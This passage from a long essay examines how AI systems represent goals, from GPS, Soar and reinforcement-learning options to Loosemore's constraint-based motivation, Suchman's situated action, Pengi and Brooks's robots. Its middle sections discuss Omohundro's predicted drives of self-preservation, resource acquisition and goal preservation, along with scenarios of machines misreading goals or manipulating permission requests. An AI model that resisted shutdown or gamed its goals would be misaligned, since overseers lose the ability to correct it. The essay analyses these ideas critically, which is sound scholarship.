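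How a problem was described mattered as much for Soar as it had for GPS. In one experiment, Soar learned 35 standard sequences of moves that together solve any eight puzzle for a given target. People had designed two representations of the board. With the first, a plain grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 rules. The second recorded where each tile was relative to where it belonged. With this representation and a more gradual test for success, Soar needed only 61 rules, which also worked for other targets.

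### How far Soar's builders think it reaches

Soar's builders list eleven hypotheses about general intelligence, including that a symbolic system of goals controls it, that any decision can become the object of a subgoal, and that all goals arise from impasses. They present Soar as an incomplete implementation of these ideas. Their 1987 list of missing parts includes deliberate planning, taking on new tasks automatically, creating new representations, and interacting with the outside world. They write that until Soar could acquire a task from its surroundings, its knowledge was "simply posited" and put directly into its memory.

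By 1991 Soar could stack blocks using a camera and a robot arm, but Rosenbloom and colleagues still described large gaps. When goals interfered with each other, as in the Sussman anomaly, Soar backtracked or used extra knowledge, and they were unsure how easily it could do better. It also relied on 55 default rules, without which it could fall into an endless series of impasses. They suggested that some of these rules must be innate.

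The most important gap for the dispute over goals is that the programmer chose Soar's top-level goals. Rosenbloom and colleagues accept that a general intelligence would need its own motives for choosing one task over another, which conflicts with the hypothesis that all goals arise from impasses. The host who turned back from the kettle when her guest began to cry had not reached an impasse, since she knew how to go on making tea. Soar could imitate her if it had a rule that rejected tea-making in such cases, but that rule would replace the concern for her guest that made her stop.

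Researchers have since built Soar programs for more than puzzles. In a 48-hour military exercise in 1997, Soar programs flew simulated aircraft alongside other programs and people. But most of the hundred or more systems built on Soar still perform toy tasks, and the project has not yet achieved its general aim. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes building blocks for agents whose capabilities "approach those found in humans", and Soar's website says the project intends "ultimately" to cover the full range of tasks. Research continues, and Soar's publication list for 2026 includes a paper by Steven Jones, Robert Wray and Laird on resolving conflicts between the constraints an agent works under.

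Much of the recent work connects Soar to large language models, which can supply knowledge that nobody has written as rules. *CogRec* (2025), a recommender system, queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from ordinary language. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a language model translates a person's words into symbols for a Soar agent that controls a robot.

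These combinations address the objection that GPS and early Soar depended on hand-written descriptions, because a language model has often learned from human writing that a person can stand on a box. They also create a new risk, because chunking saves whatever a subgoal produced, and a wrong answer from the language model can become a lasting rule unless something checks it first.

### Options: skills as steps in a plan

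Current versions of Soar can also adjust some of their preferences according to reward. A reinforcement learning system learns nearly everything from reward, and often starts with no rules about the task. It usually learns which small action to take in each state, and this becomes slow when a task needs thousands of actions.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, proposed a longer unit called an option, which has three parts:

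- an **initiation set**, the states in which the option may start
- a **policy**, which picks actions while the option is running
- a **termination condition**, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

"Leave by the north door" can be an option. The agent can start it anywhere in the room, its policy moves the agent towards the door, and it ends at the doorway.

To plan with options, a system needs a model of each one that predicts how much reward it will collect along the way and where it will end. The system can then estimate the value *V* of a state *s*, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, by repeating the update

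*V*(*s*) ← max over options *o* of [ *r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *o*) *V*(*s*′) ].

Here *r* is the expected reward while the option runs. The sum is over the states *s*′ where the option might end, and *p* is the probability of ending there, reduced more the longer it takes. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, so the formula covers single actions too.

Sutton, Precup and Singh tested this on a grid of four rooms joined in a ring by four doorways, with the target in one of the doorways. With single actions, two rounds of updates give values only to cells within two steps of the target. With options for walking to each doorway, the first round gives values to every cell in the two rooms beside the target, and the second does the same for the other two rooms. When the target is in the middle of a room, the doorway options can't reach it on their own, so the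 system needs single actions as well.

An option need not contain a goal in the sense used here. During training, the learner may receive a reward for reaching a subgoal such as a doorway. After training, the policy may be only a table of which way to step in each cell, with nothing that marks the doorway as a goal. Its behaviour then looks purposeful, like the kettle's, although the planner that selects the option may well represent the doorway as a place to get to.

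### Which subgoals are worth learning

In the four-room experiment, people chose the doorways as subgoals. A system that chooses its own subgoals has an enormous number of candidates, since it could learn an option for reaching any state or any condition it can detect. Most would be useless, and each one it keeps slows planning by adding another choice. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem option discovery.

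One early approach looks for bottlenecks, places that many successful paths pass through. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto used it in 2001 to find doorways. It works well in buildings, but many tasks have nothing like a doorway, and the learner must succeed a few times before it has any successful paths to compare. The option-critic method, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published in 2017, instead adjusts the options directly to increase reward. Without added constraints, it often produces options that stop after a single step, or one option that does the whole task. Both can earn plenty of reward, so maximizing reward does little to make the learner divide a task in a way that will help with the next one.

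In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and colleagues (2023) argue that most earlier methods make a different mistake by ignoring the main task's reward while learning a skill. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for crossing a puddle and earns a bonus of 5 for reaching a door. If it is trained only to reach the door, it learns the shortest route, which goes through the puddle, and that skill is of little use to a planner trying to maximise points. In a reward-respecting subtask, the learner maximises the sum of the main task's reward up to the moment it stops, the estimated value of the state where it stops, and the bonus. Going through the puddle now earns 10 points less than walking round it, so the robot learns to walk round.

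In tests on small grid worlds, options learned this way were much more likely to help planning than shortest routes to bottlenecks or options from the option-critic. This method narrows the search for good subgoals, but something still has to determine which features of the world should get a bonus.

Sutton's OaK proposal (short for "options and knowledge") is meant to fill that gap. He presented it in August 2025 as an architecture that would reach superintelligence by learning from its own experience. The system constructs a new feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option for it and a model of that option, and plans with the model. What it learns from planning helps it construct better features, and the cycle repeats for as long as the system runs.

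If OaK worked, it would answer the objection about hand-written subgoals more completely than Soar does, since the system would create its own vocabulary for describing the world as well as its own subgoals. A planner that had no built-in concept of ladders might learn to represent "can be stood on" because that feature proved useful. But Sutton presented a design, not a complete working system. The design depends on networks that keep learning for a lifetime without losing old skills, and on a reliable way to invent good features. Neither problem had a settled solution. A person would still define the reward, which for Sutton is the source of every other goal.

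### Shorter horizons and learned world models

Experiments better support a more modest claim, that dividing a long task helps a learner even when it has plenty of data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Seohong Park and colleagues trained systems on recordings of past behaviour in difficult simulated tasks, such as guiding a humanoid through a giant maze and solving a 24-button puzzle with a robot arm. Even with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount, standard methods levelled off well below full success.

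Park and colleagues attribute this to how these methods estimate the value of each state from their own estimate for the next one. Over a task of 1,000 steps, an error can pass through 1,000 such estimates, or only 20 if the method looks 50 steps ahead each time. They found that several ways of shortening this chain of estimates raised performance substantially. The best results came from SHARSA, a simple method in which an upper level proposes a state some way ahead and a lower level acts to reach it.

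This supports the defenders of goals, because subgoals help neural networks trained on data as well as programs that search through symbols. We can learn little from it about open worlds, because people chose the tasks, collected the recordings and specified the final goals, and every test took place in simulation.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun notes that most existing methods for hierarchical planning need somebody to define the intermediate actions beforehand. He wants the hierarchy itself to be learned, and proposes a stack of learned world models, which predict what will happen after an action. An upper level predicts far ahead in little detail, and each step of its plan becomes a subgoal for the level below, which predicts a shorter stretch in more detail. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level might plan to reach the airport, and a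 much lower one might plan the movements needed to get up from a chair.

V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, plans robot movements without hand-written operators. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it compares the predicted effects of many possible movements, starts on the best sequence, and plans again. In two laboratories that were absent from its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot system trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. But for these longer tasks the researchers still had to supply a series of pictures showing the intermediate stages, whereas GPS had divided problems into subgoals itself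 in 1957.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner et al., 2022) describes Director, a system that chooses its own subgoals. Every eight steps, its upper level picks a situation in the system's learned representation of the world, and its lower level earns reward for getting close to it. Using Director, a simulated four-legged robot with its own camera learned to cross mazes that were too large for similar systems without an upper level. The researchers chose the eight-step interval, built the mazes, and set the reward for reaching the far end.

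## Stating abstract goals: the case against the goal stack

GPS, Soar and Director all work towards top-level goals that a program can check with a simple test, such as whether eight tiles are in order or a simulated robot has reached the far end of a maze. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI developer, thinks such programs run into trouble when given goals as abstract as the ones people live by. He argued this on internet mailing lists from 2005 and in a 2014 symposium paper, and he came to believe that no real general AI will run on a goal stack.

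Much of Loosemore's argument is against the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their builders explicitly counteract these tendencies. Loosemore thinks Omohundro tacitly assumes that these systems will use a goal stack. If Loosemore is right, the prediction may apply only to machines that nobody will manage to build.

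### From a red pyramid to "improve thyself"

Around 2008, Loosemore argued with Mark Waser about Omohundro's paper on a mailing list for AGI researchers. Loosemore accepted that a goal stack more or less works for a goal like "put the red pyramid on top of the green block". In STRIPS terms, this goal is a single condition that an operator can add and the program can check.

His contrasting example was "improve thyself". No operator adds the condition "the system is better", so means-ends analysis has nothing to look up. Something first has to replace the phrase with conditions that operators can bring about. For the tea robot these might be "tea takes under four minutes", "the robot knows fifty recipes" or "the battery lasts all day". These readings are all reasonable, but they lead to different robots. A robot that aims only for speed might stop asking whether the guest takes milk. The stack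 only stores the goal it receives, so something else has to choose between the readings, and the design doesn't include it. Loosemore concluded that the behaviour of such a system is completely indeterminate. He suspected that a goal like "be rational" would produce outbursts of random behaviour.

Adding another goal, "interpret your goals sensibly", doesn't help much, because the program would need an interpretation of that too.

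Waser disagreed entirely. He said the goal was indeterminate only because Loosemore had given no way to evaluate it, and he offered a longer version in which the system should become better at reaching "an arbitrary set of goals" that people will choose later. This version is better because it suggests a test. A programmer could give the robot a hundred sample tasks before and after each change, and keep the changes that help it complete more of them.

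But someone has to choose the hundred tasks. A change that helps with kitchen work may make the robot worse at conversation, and "an arbitrary set of goals" gives us no way to weigh one against the other. The test also needs tasks whose success a program can check. We would have to leave out "the guest feels welcome" or replace it with something cruder, such as "the guest smiles", which the robot could achieve without making the guest feel welcome. So Waser is right that people can make an abstract goal more definite, but they do it by choosing a measure, and the program then pursues that measure.

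### Motivation as many weak constraints

Loosemore's alternative first appeared on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technologies. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), Loosemore describes an intelligence whose underlying motivational system determines what it feels compelled to do. The default motivation is curiosity. Without it, he writes, the system "just lies in the crib and dribbles". Two months later, in a message quoted in Michael Wilson's *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005), he added that the motivational system would be distinct from the "immediate goal stack", though related to it. At this point Loosemore still kept a stack for immediate goals but put the motivational system in charge of it.

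He describes that something else most clearly in *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), where he compares thinking to a soup of molecules. Many simple agents (small processing units) keep adjusting their states to fit their neighbours. Outside factors fix the states of some agents. Those linked to the eye, for example, depend on the light that reaches the retina. Others belong to the motivational system and push the rest towards wanting certain things. Thoughts form around these fixed agents and keep changing.

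Loosemore calls this process weak constraint relaxation. A constraint is weak if the system can break it but incurs a penalty for doing so. Relaxation means making small changes that lower the total penalty until no small change lowers it further.

To see how this differs from a stack, suppose a robot is making tea when its guest begins to cry. It has two units, "make tea" and "sit with guest", each of which can be on or off. Two constraints favour making tea: the guest asked for it, and the kettle is already on. Five favour sitting down: the guest is crying, he is alone, he is looking at the robot, the tea can wait, and company usually helps. The robot gets one point for each constraint it satisfies. It loses three points if both units are on, because it can't do both at once.

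| Units that are on | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Make tea | 2 |
| Both | 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 |
| Sit with guest | 5 |

The robot starts with only "make tea" on. Switching on "sit with guest" raises the score from 2 to 4, and then switching off "make tea" raises it to 5. No further change raises it, so the robot goes to its guest. No part of the program has to calculate the total, because each unit adds up only the constraints attached to it. If a fault deletes any one of the five reasons for sitting down, the three scores become 2, 3 and 4, and the robot still goes to its guest.

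In the tea robot's goal stack, a single bad entry can redirect the whole system. Loosemore wants to avoid this by spreading the motivation over a very large number of constraints. Many small constraints would each cover part of "the guest feels welcome", so no single statement would have to define it. But something still has to supply the constraints and their weights, and in this example those numbers determine in advance what the robot will do.

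Loosemore argues that a motivational system of this kind would be extremely stable. If an AI starts out broadly empathic towards people, a bizarre new motive would break so many constraints that the system would always settle back. He thinks a cosmic ray hitting the AI's hardware would be about as likely to give it violent motives as one hitting a person would be to give them a working third arm. He thinks humans are not safe because evolution also gave them selfish and aggressive modules, which an AI's designer could leave out.

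The example supports part of this, since the robot tolerates the loss of a constraint. But stability doesn't guarantee good motives. If a thousand constraints jointly favoured something slightly wrong, the system would be just as stable and harder to correct. Relaxation can also get stuck. If the penalty for having both units on were six points instead of three, switching on "sit with guest" would lower the score from 2 to 1, and switching off "make tea" first would lower it to 0. The robot would therefore carry on making tea, even though sitting with the guest instead would score 5.

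### How old the target was

In October 2005, Loosemore told the SL4 list that early AI researchers had noticed high-level reasoning in people and wrongly assumed that it could be the foundation of a mind. He wanted software that would let researchers build a hundred different cognitive systems and compare them within a week. Wilson replied that at least a third of the AI books on his shelf made the same observation, which had been insightful in about 1985. He thought nobody on the list used the approach Loosemore was attacking, except possibly the team behind Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in logical form. Researchers had already tried thousands of neural-network designs and hundreds of hybrids.

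Earlier work on motivation supports Wilson. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, write that people have several independent motivators, so a single top-level goal can't explain their behaviour. Their account of the basic features of motivation comes partly from a 1967 paper by Simon, who co-created GPS. In 1995, ten years before Loosemore proposed his motivational system, Philippe Morignot and Barbara Hayes-Roth's *Why does an Agent Act* presented a program that uses motivations to choose among its goals and generate new ones.

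An old criticism can still be correct, and this one still applied to some people who forecast the behaviour of future AI. Two years after this exchange, Omohundro's paper described self-improving systems that represent their goals as explicit utility functions. Loosemore insisted that he was describing the people on the list. In a second reply, Wilson said that Loosemore might be talking about him but was not describing his approach. Wilson also pointed out that nobody had built a complete AGI by any method, so the lack of one did not count against Loosemore's opponents in particular.

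### Zero against seven billion

Nine years later Loosemore made that comparison anyway. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which he presented at a Stanford symposium, divides designs for general AI into two classes.

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Symbols that each stand for something in the world | Elements that may have no clear meaning on their own |
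| Inside each element | No active machinery | Active machinery, whose interactions shape the behaviour of the whole |
| Thinking | Logical operations on statements that have degrees of truth | Elements change state to satisfy many weak constraints |
| Motivation | Goal statements, a way of splitting them into subgoals, and an expected utility to maximise | The same relaxation process, with much less reliance on explicit goals |

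He describes the goal machinery in Canonical Logical AI as an extrapolation from Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis. Among systems that work at or near the human level, he counts no Canonical Logical AIs and about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people.

The zero is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know how such machines will inevitably behave. After decades of research, it is also some evidence that the approach is hard to extend. But Loosemore compares machines that people have tried to build with brains that evolved. In 1900, the same comparison would have set no aeroplanes against billions of birds, and an engineer who concluded that wings must flap would have been wrong. If we count only machines, the count for swarm relaxation is also zero. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore concedes that nobody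 has built a general AI this way and that there is little or no research on using the method for a whole architecture. The seven billion brains share one basic design, so they show that this design works, but not that its method of motivation is the reason.

It is also doubtful that people belong only in the swarm class. Loosemore bases his claim that weak constraints best describe human cognition on 1986 work by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of neural-network models. This is plausible for recognising a face or noticing that a friend is upset. But people also write shopping lists, and couples plan backwards from a wedding date. Human brains evidently support explicit goals and subgoals, even if their neurons work by relaxation. Loosemore lets a Canonical Logical AI contain neural networks as subsystems. He could also let a swarm contain a goal stack, which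 is roughly what he proposed in 2005.

Many designs fit neither class. Soar reasons with symbols but chooses operators by preferences, without an expected utility function. Morignot and Hayes-Roth's program combines explicit goals with several motivations. The AGI researcher Pei Wang wants a system with several separately specified goals, some of them vague, according to the conclusions quoted in *[link] Pei Wang*. Large language models have internal elements with no clear individual meaning, but they compute each output in a fixed series of steps, without settling into a stable state. They are also more general than any logic-based system yet built, which favours Loosemore's view of the basic elements but does little to confirm his account of motivation.

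Waser had already argued that the difference between the two kinds of motivation was not fundamental. He said that every constraint system has a utility function equal to the weighted sum of its urges and constraints, and that a system with several weighted goal stacks could imitate the constraint system. The crying guest is a small example, since the score in the table is already a utility function. But a program that imitated Loosemore's system would have hundreds of goals active at once, most of them partly satisfied. It would still have goals but no longer a stack, because it would not work on the newest goal first and remove it when done.

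A commenter on the internet forum LessWrong made a simpler case for goals. He found it hard to imagine an agent that could do varied, difficult things in a complex environment without forming goals and subgoals, since such tasks need plans with many steps. Dividing a long problem into shorter ones does save an enormous amount of search, which supports his view. His argument counts against doing without goals altogether, but not against Loosemore's 2005 design, which still uses a stack to handle the steps. Loosemore's question was what put the top-level goal on the stack.

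### Understanding an instruction and following it

Loosemore's 2014 paper is mainly an attack on stories about disastrous AI. In one, by Gary Marcus, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines a superintelligence that relies on a neural network to recognise smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Loosemore argues that the machines in these stories are logically incoherent, although the stories might seem to help his case, since in each of them a machine finds an unintended reading of an abstract goal.

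Loosemore reasons that a superintelligent machine would know its own reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut searches short. If its engineers told it that the drip plan resulted from such a failure, it would have to ignore them for the disaster to happen. Loosemore says this requires a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", an inability to doubt a conclusion once the machine has reached it. A machine that knew it was fallible couldn't consistently hold to this doctrine. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system.

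Loosemore doesn't separate two possible mistakes. The machine might be wrong that a drip would maximise pleasure as its program defines it. The engineers' protest is then useful evidence, and ignoring it would be bad reasoning. Or the machine might be right about the drip, while the engineers wrote a definition of pleasure that doesn't match what they meant. The machine could understand this mismatch perfectly, hold no contradictory beliefs, and still have no reason to stop, because its goal refers to their definition, not their intentions.

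Rob Bensinger had answered this kind of argument the year before in his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He argued that a system can understand what its programmers intended without being motivated to do it, so they have to build in that motivation before the system is powerful enough to be dangerous. Similarly, people who know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children still use contraception without thinking they have made an error.

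On SL4 in 2005, Brian Atkins had raised the same objection, asking where exactly in its processing an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore replied that understanding can override a built-in motive. He sometimes shouts at his son under stress, regrets it afterwards, and would gladly switch off his anger for good. He says this wish comes from pure self-knowledge, but it seems more likely to come from caring about his son, in which case he is judging one motive by another. An AI with only one motive would have no other motive to judge it by. Luke Muehlhauser presses Goertzel on this point in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, saying he can't see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal is "stupid" and change it.

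Loosemore's better argument concerns what he calls checking code, which would make a machine ask its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky worried that a machine designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to ask first would rewire anybody before asking. He is right, as long as permission is a precondition of every action and not another quantity to maximise. But someone still has to define what counts as an action and what counts as asking. A machine could phrase its request so that hardly anyone would refuse. "Get honest permission" is an abstract goal too, so it has the same problem as "improve thyself".

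A defender of Loosemore could say that no sensible engineer would cut a goal off from the machine's other knowledge. If the machine used a single concept of happiness both to understand people and to pursue its goal, whatever it learned about happiness would improve both, which would be an advantage over a goal with a fixed definition. But the goal would have to refer to the right concept. As it learns, a machine may form separate concepts of what makes people happy, what they say makes them happy, and what makes them smile.

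### What Omohundro's predictions require

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reasons that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. By the same reasoning, in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot should want money for chess books and tutors, and copies of itself in different places so that losing one would matter less. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 talk, he applies the argument to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever its design, including neural nets and theorem provers.

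The argument for self-protection requires a system that pursues some end over time and can represent that a shutdown would get in the way, but the system doesn't need a goal stack. Most chess programs don't meet these requirements. Deep Blue, for example, searched through board positions, which contained no information about its power supply. This is a good reason to doubt that existing chess programs have a drive to protect themselves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects to applying the argument to AI "of the kind we already have". The argument could still apply to a robot whose model of the world included itself.

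Loosemore's own design could meet both conditions. A machine with lasting empathy for people would have a reason to stay on while they needed its help. He also wrote in 2011 that such a machine would keep its original motivations if it had the chance to redesign itself. This is very close to Omohundro's prediction that systems will preserve their utility functions, though Loosemore reached it without assuming a goal stack.

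In the earlier exchange with Waser, he had argued the opposite. He said he could imagine rewiring himself, as an experiment, to enjoy something he did not currently want, so a mind with his kind of motivational system need not protect its present drives. Waser answered that this is a stronger goal, such as curiosity, overriding a weaker one. That seems right, and it suggests that a system would protect its strong motives more than its weak ones. Omohundro himself allows a few exceptions, such as a machine that might add a taste for retaliation to its values and let an opponent see it as a deterrent.

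Loosemore's charge of a hidden assumption is strongest against the prediction that AI systems will make their goals explicit. Omohundro begins with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, and each trip would seem like an improvement. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. He cites a theorem from economics that an agent that can't be exploited in this way behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

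However, "as if" only describes behaviour. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent contains a written utility function, any more than a kettle's behaviour implies a stored goal of boiling water. Omohundro argues for a written one on the grounds that a system planning to rewrite itself needs to be clear about what the changes are for. That may well be true, but such a system doesn't need to keep its goals in a stack.

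| Predicted tendency | What the argument needs |
|---|---|
| Staying switched on | An end pursued over time, and a model of the world that includes the system itself |
| Improving itself | The ability to change itself and to tell which changes help |
| Keeping its present goals | Strong goals, by which it judges any change to itself |
| Making its goals explicit | Plans to rewrite itself, and goals that are unclear in its current design |
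| Taking resources regardless of others | An end that more resources always serve, and no strong concern for others |

The last tendency led Omohundro to compare a chess robot to a human sociopath. Loosemore claims that only a machine with the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility could be so single-minded, and that the whole analysis is therefore moot. But a machine could doubt all its conclusions and still gather resources as insurance against being wrong. The goal matters more. A robot that stops once the guest has tea has little use for a second kettle, while one that tries to make it as certain as possible that the guest has tea can always use another spare. Loosemore's many constraints might restrain such a robot if they included concern for other people. Omohundro explicitly allows that the drives can be counteracted, and this would be one way to do it.

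Waser thought the assumption that mattered was optimisation. A system that optimises its ability to achieve goals will tend to improve itself almost by definition, whatever form its motivation takes. People may or may not build general systems that optimise so strongly. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* saw no tendency for developers to build more capable programs along the lines Omohundro assumes, and thought the reverse might be true. Some language-model agents have since taken up subgoals that nobody requested, though they have no goal stack like the tea robot's.

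## Acting on a plan when the world changes

The tea robot plans to put a teabag in the cup, fill the kettle, switch it on, pour the water and carry the cup to the guest. Suppose the guest empties the kettle to rinse it out just after the robot has filled it. The plan was correct when the planner made it, but a robot that simply follows it will now switch on an empty kettle, have no water to pour, and carry over a cup with a dry teabag in it.

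Kaelbling (1987) wrote in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that following a plan blindly is acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered domains, but not for more intelligent agents elsewhere. Planning researchers already knew this. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, which used STRIPS, stored each plan together with the conditions that the remaining steps relied on. After every action, it looked for the latest point in the plan from which it could still continue, so it could skip a step that had unexpectedly become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If it found no such point, it planned again. With this method, the tea robot would find the kettle empty and refill it.

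Several critics in the 1980s argued that, even with such repairs, following a plan is the wrong model of everyday action.

### Suchman's photocopier

Lucy Suchman made this case as an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Her report *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a 1987 book of the same name, begins with two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with only a destination, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point towards his destination at any moment but can't describe his course.

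Suchman claims that all action is basically like the Trukese navigator's. She calls it situated action, meaning that its course depends on circumstances as they arise. People make plans beforehand, consult them on the way and use them afterwards to explain what they did, but the plans don't determine what happens. Her 1987 book compares a plan to a map, which doesn't control the traveller's movements (quoted in Svein, 2023, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*).

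The contrast between the navigators is probably too sharp. It comes from an article by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, who later described how navigators from a nearby island memorized star courses and tracked their progress against reference islands. Even in Suchman's account, the Trukese navigator has a goal, so her example counts against detailed plans much more than against goals.

Her main evidence comes from a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system asked users what they wanted to copy, selected a plan for that job and displayed it as instructions, one step at a time. It started from the last step and checked that step's conditions, rather than going through the steps in a fixed order. If a condition didn't hold, it went back to the earlier step that would bring it about. The system reasoned backward as the tea robot does, but a person carried out the actions.

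Suchman videotaped people using the machine for the first time, some in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they thought was going on. One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so they first had to copy the journal page by page to make an unbound master. At one point they restarted the job to reduce the page size. The journal was already on the glass and the cover was closed, so the system correctly skipped to "Start".

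Later they finished the master, found that their two-sided copies had come out in the wrong order, and restarted again. The system displayed the instructions for copying a bound document, because their job description still said "bound" and the machine had no record that they now had loose sheets. They waited, and one of them opened and closed part of the copier in the hope that "it'll think we're done". Eventually they realised that the document was no longer bound and that they should change their answer to that question.

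Other users had different troubles with the same cause.

| What the users did | What the machine could detect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed a whole unit of the copier when they should have closed only a cover inside it | The unit is closed | The system displayed the earlier instruction to open the unit. Users took it for a new step and went round in a loop |
| Expected five copies, got one page of the master, and thought they had made a mistake | One page copied, as planned | The system displayed the next step and no explanation |
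| Loaded only the first page of a longer document | A document is in the feeder | The machine made four copies of that page. The user loaded page two, and the system displayed an instruction to remove it |

A colleague watching over their shoulders would have sorted out most of this in seconds. The machine detected only a few traces of what people did and matched them to a plan it had chosen from their first answers. Suchman chose tasks because they had given new users trouble, so her tapes can't be used to estimate how often such a system fails, but they are much better evidence of why it fails. The program updated its place in the plan whenever a sensor reading changed, but it could not revise its assumption about what the users were trying to do.

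### Pengi: attacking bees without a plan

Suchman describes how people act but gives no design for a machine that acts the same way. Phil Agre and David Chapman at MIT tried to build one. Their program Pengi plays the arcade game Pengo, which Spector describes in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

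In such a game a five-move plan may be useless by the second move. People do make and follow plans, Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, concede, but "before and beneath any planning ahead, one continually decides what to do now". Pengi makes this decision afresh many times during a game:

1. Its visual system puts markers on the things that matter, such as a bee close enough to attack and a block that might hit it.
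2. It uses the markers to run simple tests, for example whether the path from the block to the bee is clear.
3. A fixed network of logic gates turns the results into proposed moves. Some proposals override others, so escaping from a bee can take priority over attacking one.
4. The penguin makes the winning move, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a block and a bee are in the same row, and the penguin is one cell away from the spot where it could kick the block. Pengi's network proposes a move to that spot. On the next cycle the penguin is in position, so the network proposes a kick. No part of Pengi stores this sequence, though an observer would say that the penguin had planned to get behind the block and kick it. If the bee leaves the row after the first move, the test for kicking fails and the network proposes a different action, without having to repair a plan.

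Pengi also does not keep a list of individual bees and their positions. A marker stands for a role, such as "the bee I am attacking", so the same gates work for any bee in that role.

Matthew Ginsberg doubted that this approach would scale. He argued that a machine that never plans needs a prepared response to every situation, and that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of objects. His test case was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged into towers in 4,596,553 ways, and ten blocks in 58,941,091. Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, presented a program in Pengi's style that could do the stacking. The program needs no table of millions of entries, because it uses roles such as "the next letter", which apply in every arrangement.

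That answers the objection about size. But although the program had no planner, Chapman still had to work out how to stack blocks and design it accordingly, just as he and Agre had worked out how Pengi should fight bees. Pengi also had a clear view of the relevant parts of the maze and played only one game.

*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) helps explain where improvisation works by examining the conventions that agents maintain in their surroundings and that simplify their activity. A cook who always puts clean pans on the left and dirty ones on the right can see what to do next without remembering or planning it. In a stranger's kitchen without this arrangement, the same cook may have to stop and think.

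### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, made a similar argument with physical robots. Robots at the time usually sensed the world, built a model of it, planned, and only then moved. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) instead divides a robot's control into activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through sensors and motors. His first robot, Allen, had three layers of control (How We Get To Next, *Animals vs Robots*). The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places it could see. Higher layers could influence lower ones, but the lowest kept avoiding obstacles whatever the others did. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

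A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. One activity steered it towards can-shaped objects until it stopped in front of one. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels had stopped turning, without any message from the steering activity, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Driving, stopping, reaching and grasping happened in the right order because each created the conditions that triggered the next. If someone took the can away, the hand didn't close, and Herbert didn't have to detect that a plan had failed.

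Brooks later explained that he rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine" but accepted partial models of the world (quoted in Anna Jordanous's retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, 2020).

His robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices, a much less controlled setting than a screen of ice blocks. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, also used related methods in its commercially successful Roomba vacuum cleaners. But cleaning floors and collecting cans both suit a machine that responds to whatever is in front of it. Herbert could not accept a request for a particular can in another room, or leave a half-full one because its owner was coming back. An engineer would have had to redesign the layers for each such change.

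### Did these systems have symbols and goals after all?

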